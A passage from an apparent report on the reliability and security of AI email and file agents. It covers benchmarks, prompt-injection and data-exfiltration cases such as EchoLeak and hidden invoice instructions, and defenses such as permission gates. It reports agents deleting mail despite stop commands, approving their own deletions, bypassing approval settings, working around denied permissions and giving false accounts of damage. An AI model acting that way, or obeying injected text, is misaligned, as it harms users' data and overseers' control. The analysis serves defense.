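AutomationBench, the test behind the Meridian example, is harder. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, built it from the kinds of work its customers had complained about, and made the tasks harder when models solved them too easily. Each task simulates a small company that uses some of 47 applications, including Gmail and Google Sheets. The agent gets one instruction and cannot ask questions. When it stops, a program checks the records and the sent mail, including whether anyone received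 a message they should not have, and the agent fails the task if any check fails.

In April 2026, the best model passed 9.9% of these tasks. Opus 5 reached 26.0% by July. On the leaderboard that now includes GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, the best score in each business area ranges from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. This is very fast progress on tasks that Zapier chose for their difficulty. The low scores are weak evidence of how well a model would handle a request to send one email to one known address. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku scored 97% in April.

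The remaining failures involve many unwanted side effects. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, an independent version of the test, gives credit for each objective instead of requiring a perfect result. Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of objectives, but its score falls to 79.3% when work with forbidden side effects is excluded. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found 0.55 violations per task for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.66 for GPT-5.5. Some much weaker models, including the small Gemma 3 models, averaged none, probably because they did too little to cause any.

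Zapier's leaderboard uses a single run of each task, and Zapier says scores typically vary by less than 1% between runs. That makes the ranking fairly dependable, but it doesn't show that an agent passes the same tasks each time. A model could pass a different half of the tasks on every run and still score 50%.

### Measuring consistency separately

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate consistency from ability. They tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words.

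For a task with success rate *p*, their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and the agent with six successes in eight runs scores 0.25. This is a strange measure for someone choosing an assistant, but it stops a model from looking more consistent merely because it has become more capable.

Consistency was low across all the models, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. A combined score for consistency, robustness and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. An agent that has handled a request successfully may therefore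 fail when its owner words the same request slightly differently.

Different measures explain part of the apparent conflict between these results and the progress on Toolathlon. Applying the consistency formula to the counts in the table gives about 0.72 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.88 for Opus 5. The gain is real but much smaller than the one in pass^3, because the formula counts the 52 tasks the older model never solved as perfectly consistent. The study was also too early to include the newest models, such as Opus 5 and Gemini 4. For someone deciding whether to hand over a task, pass^k on similar tasks is the better guide, because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

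Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its output first. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work. They consider the same agent unacceptable if it runs unattended.

### Files lost by accident

Benchmarks count failures, but they don't show how those failures harm people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files on users' own computers. In some, the agent misunderstood the goal and deleted files that the user had asked it to archive or rename. In others, it deleted more than it should have. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Another tried to delete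 a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

Zhong and colleagues analyzed the consequences in 207 of the reports, of which 158 described actual harm and 49 described a demonstrated attack. Overwriting or otherwise changing files made up 44% of the cases, deletion 39% and leaks of secrets 17%. In the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. In those that included whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

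Public reports overrepresent dramatic losses, so users cannot infer from these percentages how likely an accident is. On Drive, users could also have recovered some of the deleted files from the trash, but they would need an earlier version to restore an overwritten file.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether agents could notice such damage. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one for tidying a project, secretly destroyed files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failed ten and stopped to ask the user in the other one. They then ran it on an experimental file system that listed the changed files after each command and could restore them. With the same model, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the file system held them back until the user could review them.

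Eleven small tasks written by the people who built the file system are weak evidence for a success rate, but they suggest that many of these failures came from missing information, since the same model usually detected the damage once it was visible. On 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or moving a file, Claude Code succeeded 98% of the time without the new file system and 99% with it. It required the user's attention an average of 0.9 times per task without the new file system and 0.4 times with it.

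A mailbox agent could use the same kind of feedback. After sending the reminders, it could list the messages in the Sent folder and compare the recipients with the twelve names. This would catch any missed names and most false reports of completion, but it would be too late to stop a reminder from going to the wrong person.

### What simulated accounts leave out

Li and colleagues tested agents on a mail server on their own machines instead of Gmail, because a realistic inbox would have required hundreds of Google accounts and a reset before every run. The server is real mail software, but it doesn't reproduce Gmail's limits and quirks. AutomationBench imitates page-by-page results and common error messages, but it doesn't simulate authentication, so no agent fails because a token has expired or lacks a scope.

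The simulations also leave out people. In real use, Anna might reply while the agent is still working, or a colleague might rename the budget file after the agent finds it but before the agent shares it. When a request is unclear, an agent in AutomationBench has to guess, whereas a real one could ask its owner which budget file to share. Real use could therefore be harder or easier than the tests, depending on the task and how willing the owner is to answer questions.

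Pass^k describes repeated runs that all start from the same state, which researchers restore before each run. Nobody resets a user's live mailbox between runs, so Tuesday's run starts with whatever Monday's run left there, including any duplicate reminders, misfiled messages and new replies from people who received something by mistake.

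## Instructions hidden in emails and files

Some of the text in a live mailbox comes from people who want to misuse the agent. After the agent fetched Anna's message, the model's input held the tool definitions, the user's request and her email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. Markers show where each part begins, and companies train their models to give the user's request priority, but no software enforces that priority. A sentence in the email that reads like an instruction can therefore influence the next tool call, just as the user's request does.

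Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker puts an instruction in material that the model will read, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, explains that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no separate input for data, so this solution isn't available.

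An inbox is especially exposed because strangers can write to it directly, whereas someone who plants instructions on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit. An agent that summarizes new mail may read an attacker's email before the user does. Attackers can also put instructions in attachments and shared files. The user may notice nothing odd, because the attacker can hide the instructions in text that the mail program doesn't display. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found hidden instructions of this kind in a real phishing campaign, alongside an ordinary lure for the human reader.

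### Willison's three conditions

Willison's argument is about the theft of data. It starts from the premise that a model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is reading. An attacker can then steal data through any agent that combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out.

The untrusted content carries the instruction, the agent's access lets it find the data, and the outward channel sends the data to the attacker. The theft fails if any of these is missing, so Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid combining all three. This is hard with email because a mailbox holds private data and receives untrusted content, so a single connection that can both read and send mail meets all three conditions.

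Models have become much better at ignoring injected instructions since Willison wrote this, but his argument doesn't depend on attacks succeeding often. If an attack works 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that ignores one message will probably ignore a similar one. Still, email costs almost nothing to send, and an attacker can target many companies.

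An agent with only `gmail.readonly` access can't send mail, but it may still leak data in other ways. Willison points out that data can leave through a web request, an image loaded from an outside server, or a link the user clicks, because a web address can itself contain data. Read-only access therefore keeps data from leaving only if the agent also can't open or display addresses that an attacker chooses.

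Restricting which web addresses an agent can open is difficult to get right. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes how Anthropic limited Claude's web tool to addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and in July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following those links.

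Letting the agent write drafts but not send them is safer than letting it send. Nylas notes that the user can delete an injected draft with one click. But the user has to notice the problem before sending, and opening the message must not itself leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similarly limited permission, to email the user's own inbox without approval, but it failed the second condition. According to Willison, those emails could contain external images, so opening one could leak data, including links that let an attacker download the user's files from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage.

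Restricting the agent to mail from known senders would remove much of the untrusted content, if the software could identify those senders reliably. The email Barracuda analyzed had the same mailbox in its "From" and "To" fields, so a simple rule would have treated it as a message from the user. It also came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass reputation-based filters.

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, found a related weakness in a test of ordinary phishing emails. Some models had instructions to check whether the sender's domain matched the links in the message. This worked well until the attacker registered one domain and used it for both. Then the models missed up to half of the phishing they had previously caught. A real colleague can also pass on an attack by forwarding a stranger's email with the hidden text still in it. Accepting only known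 senders reduces the number of possible attackers, but it doesn't make the text trustworthy, and it stops the agent from helping new customers.

The remaining option is to limit the private data the agent can access. An agent with its own account has less to leak than one with access to a user's whole mailbox. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) recommends making access depend on who started the task, so that an email from outside the company can't trigger a search of the customer database. This restriction reduces the damage even when the model follows the attacker's instruction, but it also prevents the agent from answering a customer's question if the answer is in the database.

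### From a false summary to a completed transfer

A chat-only model can follow the same hidden instruction and produce a false summary. Gibney, of the security company Forcepoint, tested an unprotected email summarizer in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, and the hidden text took control of it every time. In one of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email contained a hidden instruction to add an urgent task to the summary, asking the reader to change a supplier's payment details. The company could lose a lot of money, but only if somebody believes the summary and makes the change. An employee who calls the supplier first will discover the fraud.

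An attacker who targets an agent doesn't have to persuade the user of anything. If the agent can search and send mail, it can find the data and deliver it to the attacker in a single run. The user may learn of this only from the closing message, which the same manipulated model writes. Gibney told ReversingLabs that a summarizer with permission to send email or approve requests is "a much higher-severity target".

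The invoice example also shows why agents' summaries need to be accurate. A user who approves an action after reading a false summary is deciding based on the attacker's information. Removing the agent's ability to change payment details would prevent it from making the change itself, but the user would still believe the false summary.

### Three demonstrations and one real attack

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that retrieves a company's mail and files to answer questions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. An outsider could exploit it by sending one email, and the recipient didn't have to click anything. The attack could steal any data that Copilot had retrieved and added to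 the model's input. As Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, it is a familiar type of attack that sends data out inside a web address, so Copilot didn't need permission to send mail.

Microsoft already had defenses against this. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack combined several methods to get around them, including ways to evade the classifier that looked for injected prompts and the software that removed links. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* quotes Microsoft as saying it had found no use of the flaw in real attacks. The EchoLeak attack was therefore a demonstration, but against a product that companies were using.

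In September 2025, researchers identified ShadowLeak, a flaw that affected ChatGPT through an agent connected to the user's email. According to the security company Darktrace, an attacker could steal personal data by sending the target an email with a hidden prompt. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. Like EchoLeak, it was discovered through security research rather than a known theft.

In June 2026, researchers at Varonis, which sells data security software, connected an OpenClaw agent called Pinchy to a Gmail inbox they had filled with invented business records. They tested the agent on four deceptive emails, using two models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) and two sets of instructions. One set covered only productivity, while the other also included a warning about phishing and an instruction to verify senders.

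The two simplest requests did the most damage. In one, a message supposedly from "Dan", the team lead, asked for access to a test system during an emergency. Pinchy found cloud access keys and database passwords in the mailbox and sent them to an outside Gmail address. In the other, a casual request for the week's customer export produced a file on 247 companies, with contact details, contract dates and revenue. Both requests succeeded under both sets of instructions. Pinchy did better against technical tricks. It investigated a malicious application that requested access to its Google account and stopped before granting consent. It also rejected a gift card scam under the stricter instructions, but under the basic ones it typed made-up details into the fraudulent page before recognizing the fraud.

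Varonis calls these attacks "agent phishing" and distinguishes them from prompt injection, because the requests were in plain view and could have fooled a person. Removing hidden text would therefore not have stopped Dan's email, but checking Dan's address against the company directory would have exposed it. Varonis gives no success rates.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a real invoice fraud attack that the email security company Sublime Security saw on 22 October 2026. The messages demanded about $88,000 for services from a cybersecurity company. The attacker impersonated the target company's chief executive or co-founder, wrote mostly to financial controllers, and included a fabricated earlier conversation and a discount that was about to expire. The messages also contained invisible instructions for any AI agent to forward the message and its invoice to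 an address that appeared to belong to the company's accounts payable department.

The forwarding address was at the target's own company, so a rule against sending mail outside the company wouldn't have stopped the attack. The attacker wanted the invoice to enter the normal payment process and apparently wasn't trying to steal data, so Willison's conditions don't cover this attack. When Sublime tested the message on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and others recognized the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent doesn't report that any agent at a target company forwarded the invoice.

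Attacks on agents seem to have been rare before this. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections Sublime saw in real mail tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious message as safe. Attackers had more reason to target those tools than agents while few companies let agents act on their mail, and that reason weakens as more companies allow it.

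### How often attacks succeed

*AgentDojo* (2024) was the early standard test. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues gave agents 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking and other services, and planted instructions in the data the agents read. With no defense, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in about half of the attacks. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both models and attacks have changed.

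*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models in larger and messier environments. It built 180 attacks around 15 tasks in investment banking, law and consulting, each with 115 to 328 files as well as email, chat and a calendar. The attacker was usually someone with legitimate access to a shared folder, such as a colleague or an outside collaborator. The study measured how often each model encountered the planted text and how often the attack succeeded.

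The attacks fell into two broad groups. In the first, the agent found an instruction the user didn't know about, either in an ordinary file or message or in material that the attacker's software altered while the agent worked. In the second, the user asked the agent to run a program without knowing that an attacker had supplied or replaced it. The table shows one type of attack from each group and the total.

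| Model | Read the planted text | Followed planted text | Ran a harmful program supplied by the attacker | Success across all 180 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 0% | 80% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60% | 3% | 97% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97% | 37% | 67% | 46% |
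| Kimi K3 | 90% | 43% | 73% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 27% | 73% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 17% | 100% | 52% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 97% | 67% | 83% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87% | 27% | 100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93% | 50% | 80% | 58% |

Three models read most of the planted instructions and followed none of them. This is a great improvement on the models of 2024, but each model faced only 30 attacks of this type, once each. A model that resisted all 30 could have a true failure rate of nearly 10%, and the difference between Opus 5's two failures and Sonnet 5's zero could be due to chance.

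The programs fooled nearly every model. Here the user's own request pointed the agent to the attacker's program, so the agent couldn't ignore it as a stranger's instruction. It had to inspect the program and judge whether the user would want the result. Agents refused more often when they could read the source code than when they had only a compiled version. A mailbox agent faces a similar problem when its user writes, "Follow the steps in Anna's attachment."

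Agents often refused to send protected information to an outside address, but were much more willing to put it in a shared folder or a calendar event that an unauthorized colleague could open. For a company, the outward channel in Willison's argument therefore has to include coworkers who shouldn't have the data. The user may also see no sign of an attack in the finished work. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average score on the assigned tasks, 0.877 out of 1, even though a third of the attacks on it succeeded.

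Yang and colleagues tested only three professions and didn't let attackers revise failed attempts. The overall average of 41% also depends on how many attacks of each type they included. The most successful attacks wouldn't work on an email assistant that can't run programs.

Anthropic has reported a much better result for Claude Code. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the agent with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent trials, the result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Willison welcomed the finding but wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that auto mode's check could recognize a malicious software package that looked like a normal part of setting up a project. The same doubt applies to email,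 because a fraudulent invoice can look much like a real one.

### Defenses and their costs

Newer models resist planted instructions much better, with little apparent loss in usefulness. In APEX-Harm, the share of planted instructions that succeeded fell from 50% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 37% for version 3.7 and zero for version 3.8. Average task scores in the same tests rose from 0.748 to 0.871, so the newer models didn't become safer by doing less. Training against injections probably explains part of the improvement, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of general improvements in the models. Progress was much smaller for harmful programs, whose success rate fell from 80% to 67%.

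Filters check for injected instructions before the model reads them, or for dangerous actions before the agent takes them. In AgentDojo, a detector cut the attack success rate to below 10%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks. In a separate Anthropic study that Willison reports, the check in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. Willison considers even a 99% detection rate a failure in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. This is a good reason not to give an agent extra powers just because it has a filter, but it doesn't justify rejecting filters, since they still reduce the number of successful attacks.

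Barracuda recommends a simple filter that strips hidden elements and invisible characters from an email before it reaches the model. Little useful text is lost, because legitimate senders rarely need the assistant to read something the recipient can't. In the October invoice fraud, the filter would have removed the instruction but left the fraudulent invoice for the user to assess. It does not remove instructions written in visible text.

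Another approach is to design the agent so that untrusted text can't control its actions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this with CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. One model receives the user's request, but none of the emails or files, and writes a short program that lists the steps. The other extracts information from the untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks each tool call against a set of security rules.

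For the request about Anna, the program might find her latest message, search for the budget file, share the file with her and prepare a reply. A hidden instruction in her message to forward last month's invoices would have no effect, because the program has no such step and the model reading the message can't add one. The message can still change the data a step uses. If the program takes the file's name from Anna's email, a manipulated email could give the name of the salary list instead. CaMeL would track that the name came from untrusted text, and a rule could block the sharing or require the user's approval. But someone has to write that rule and make it strict enough to catch the salary list without stopping every legitimate request.

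On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. The gap is probably larger for requests such as "Do what Anna asks in her email", because the agent can't plan the steps before reading the message. Yang and colleagues point to a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks require helpful instructions from outside sources, so a defense that ignores all outside instructions also prevents the agent from completing the tasks. CaMeL also doesn't guarantee a truthful summary, since the model that reads the email can still produce a false one.

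Removing tools is simpler. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes an MCP server for Proton Mail with a mode in which the assistant can file, label and draft messages but has no tool for sending them. The developer prefers this to refusing send requests, since no prompt can make a model use a tool it doesn't have. Nylas estimates that 80% of useful work by email agents needs no sending, though it offers no data. For Anna's request, the user would have to send the draft, which is little work for one reply but a lot for a service that answers hundreds of customers overnight.

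OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts network requests from ChatGPT that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't stop injected text from entering the conversation or making an answer less accurate. Willison likes that it relies on fixed rules instead of another model's judgment, but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at higher risk and acknowledges that it makes ChatGPT less useful.

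Considus also has a narrower restriction for users who want the agent to send mail. The server records where each address first appeared. It allows messages to addresses from the sender and recipient fields of earlier emails, but blocks any address that has appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment, unless the user adds it to a list that the assistant can't edit. This would probably have stopped an agent from forwarding the October invoice, because the forwarding address was in the hidden text. It would still allow a reply to Anna, whose address is in the "From" field of her message, but it would also allow a reply to the outsider who called himself Dan.

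## Limits stated in the prompt and limits enforced by software

Considus' restriction works even if an attacker has fooled the model, because the server checks each address after the model has chosen it. If the user instead typed "Only write to people who have written to me," the model would probably obey most of the time, but nothing would stop a message that broke the rule.

The rule "Do not delete anything until I approve" can also be stated in the prompt or enforced by software. In the prompt, it protects the mailbox only if it is still in the model's input and the model follows it every time it chooses a tool call. A confirmation gate in the software holds every delete call until the user clicks to approve it, even if the rule is no longer in the model's input or the model has inferred that the user would agree.

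### The inbox that OpenClaw cleared

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, relied on a limit stated in the prompt. On 23 February 2026, she posted that her OpenClaw agent had started rapidly deleting her inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

The agent was running on a Mac mini, and Yue was following it on her phone. Her screenshot shows that she asked it at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it three times to stop, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. Yue ran to the computer and killed the processes, according to the Tom's Hardware article *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

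Goldman (2026) says in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agents deleted the entire inbox, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that they deleted hundreds of emails. At least one command was meant to move mail to the trash, so some of the emails may have been recoverable.

Yue explained that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens the conversation, and the agent lost her instruction. She called it a "rookie mistake". Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of the messages in her screenshot consisted of that word alone, which may be why the software treated them as ordinary conversation.

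Afterwards the agent apologized and said it would save her request as a permanent rule in a memory file that survives compaction. A rule stored there is less likely to be lost, but it still depends on the model following it.

### How compaction loses an instruction

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. A mailbox agent fills the window quickly because every message it opens stays in its input. When the window is nearly full, many agents compact the conversation, which means a model summarizes the earlier text and the software replaces that text with the summary. The summary is mainly meant to keep the task going, so it tends to record the goal and the next steps, and it can omit a condition on how to do the task without anyone noticing.

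*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated Yue's situation with an agent that used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had a mailbox of 460 emails. Its five tools let it list emails, read one, delete one, send one and search contacts. The researchers told the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The delete tool had no separate approval step, so this instruction was the only protection.

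The mailbox contained about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000. The researchers used OpenClaw's summarization prompt, which has a section for the user's constraints. From then on, a scripted user sent only messages like "Keep going."

Twenty sessions reached compaction, and the researchers continued each one five times with different wording. The agent had deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 of the 100 continuations.

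The summary had kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 continuations. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the constraint (37%). These rates are less precise than the sample size suggests because the 100 continuations share 20 summaries.

When the researchers restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one remaining case, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. Forgetting was the larger problem, but a working software gate would have stopped these 13 deletions too.

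A broader test used 15 constraints, such as drafting emails but never sending them, in long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. The summaries kept an average of 17% of the constraints across eight compaction methods, but the results varied widely. With OpenClaw's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in research tasks, 88% in tool-using sessions and only 7% in chats. The researchers also tested six methods on 126 constraints that people had written in real software projects, and none kept more than 29%.

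For six constraints, the study also measured how often a tool-using agent's next actions complied. The agent complied 28% of the time when nobody had stated the constraint, and 32% when someone had stated it before compaction. With the full conversation in its input, it complied 73% of the time, so a long conversation weakens an instruction even without compaction. When the constraint came after the summary, right before the next request, the agent complied 99.7% of the time.

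Users can make a constraint a little more likely to be retained by calling it important, which raised retention from 9% to 22% for one method in tool-using sessions. Repeating the constraint also helped, though the benefit leveled off after about 30 repetitions. Developers can do more by telling the summarizing model to preserve constraints, which raised retention in chats from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another.

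The best remedy was to store constraints separately from the summary. A small model read each user message as it arrived and copied any lasting instructions to a list, which the software added after the summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the setting, and raised compliance to between 93% and 96%. The lowest rate was for constraints on actions, such as "don't delete", of which it kept 88%.

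Wang and colleagues mostly tested small or open-weight models because flagship models with longer context windows were too expensive. The GPT-5.4-mini runs alone cost about $800. Current assistants may forget much less often than the models tested, but a developer who wants an approval rule to hold every time still needs something other than the model's memory to enforce it.

### What a gate has to cover

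*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and sorts them partly by how they enforce a user's rules. At one end, a system relies on the agent to do its best to follow them, as Yue did. Twelve of the 21 instead use ordinary code or ask the user, so a model doesn't decide whether a tool call goes through.

They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found gaps in the gates. With Claude's email permission set to "Needs approval", Claude once created a draft without asking. In the browser's log, the call was labeled as needing no approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the prompt, but that explanation is weak evidence of the cause. A draft does little harm, but a user who chooses that setting expects to be asked. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action covered by a permission. Its agent mode,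 which used a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking. Both companies have since changed their products, but a gate on one route to an account still doesn't restrict access by another route.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to try alternatives after a user denies permission. This is often useful, as when an agent that can't share a file offers to summarize it. But a user who refuses to let an agent delete messages may find them archived instead. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data.

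Gates that check each call separately can also fail because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, an action can be acceptable by itself and still complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose the user has told the agent not to give outsiders the budget, and the agent moves the file into a folder that a supplier can open. A gate on sharing would let this through because the call is a move. To catch it, the software has to check who will be able to read the file afterwards.

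### What the person has to see

A gate works only if the user can tell a good call from a bad one. The call that shared the budget file identified it as `f-7291`, so a user shown the raw call couldn't tell whether it was the right file. The software should look up the file's name and folder and show them with Anna's full address and the access she will get. For an email, the user needs to see all the recipients, the text and the attachments. For a bulk deletion, the number of messages matters most, but the user also needs to see a sample and whether the messages will go to the trash.

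This information should come from the call and the account, not from a summary by the model, which an attacker may have manipulated.

Many products show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that ask only whether to allow an action, with no context, and finds that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on one line. In the file-loss reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, user review played a part in 105 of 290 cases, including 31 in which users had approved uninformative prompts. One prompt showed a short command to run a setup script. The command looked routine but could do whatever the script contained.

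*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action, and that irreversible actions should require extra confirmation.

### People who approve by habit

Even a good permission prompt doesn't help someone who doesn't read it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people who used AI agents about their habits before a small experiment. Three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The study recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, so the exact proportions mean little, but people who use agents regularly see the most prompts.

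*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three kinds of gate on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

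One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and private data.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
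| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excess actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who saw every action still let through two-fifths of the unrequested ones. Showing people fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. The group with rules did worst, mainly because it chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and then approved most of the actions it was asked about. Yan found a statistically significant difference in blocking between this group and the first, but not between this group and the second after correcting for multiple comparisons.

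Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which a person might welcome, but only 21% of the first group and 30% of the second let it post publicly that they were traveling. The study involved no real money or mail, and an 11-minute session can't show how bored a typical worker gets after three months of prompts.

Habitual approval causes another problem if software learns from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. An assistant that stops asking about a type of action because its user has approved it 50 times may be acting on a preference the user never had.

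### When the user is away

If nobody answers an approval request, the software can wait, cancel the action or go ahead. Going ahead defeats the purpose of asking, and cancelling may leave the task half finished. Waiting is usually safest, but the situation may change before the user answers. If the agent asks at 2 am to send Anna the budget file and the user approves at 9, Anna may already have the file from someone else. The software should therefore check the email thread again before sending, and drop requests that are too old.

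Even starting a task late can cause this problem. When Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks in Cowork, its general-purpose desktop agent, they ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. Otherwise, according to Willison (2026), Cowork delayed the task until the computer woke or the user reopened the app. A reminder meant to go out before a meeting could go out after it.

It helps to give the agent overnight work that needs no approval. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer of the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that scanning LinkedIn messages or tracking news was reasonable, but he was doubtful about answering customer feedback. An agent can also draft replies overnight for the user to review in the morning. Reviewing ten drafts together takes less effort than answering ten interruptions, but it makes approving them all at once tempting.

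### Undo, delays, caps and advance approval

Other safeguards depend less on someone paying attention at the right moment. They would have affected Yue's inbox differently from a mistaken reply to Anna.

| Safeguard | Yue's inbox | A mistaken reply to Anna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation gate | Stops the first deletion | Stops the reply if the user notices the mistake |
| Undo | Restores the mail while it is in the trash | Does nothing once she has it |
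| Delayed sending | Does nothing | Gives the user time to cancel |
| Cap of 20 operations an hour | Stops the agent after 20 deletions | Does nothing |
| Advance approval for colleagues' addresses | Does nothing | Lets the reply through if Anna is a colleague |

Undo is the least intrusive because the user doesn't have to do anything when the agent is right. It works best with a list of what the agent changed, so that the user notices mistakes in time to reverse them.

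A delay before sending gives the user a few minutes to cancel an email, but silence counts as approval. That is fine for a routine reply when the user is at the computer, but overnight the delay only postpones a mistake because the user is unlikely to be there to cancel it.

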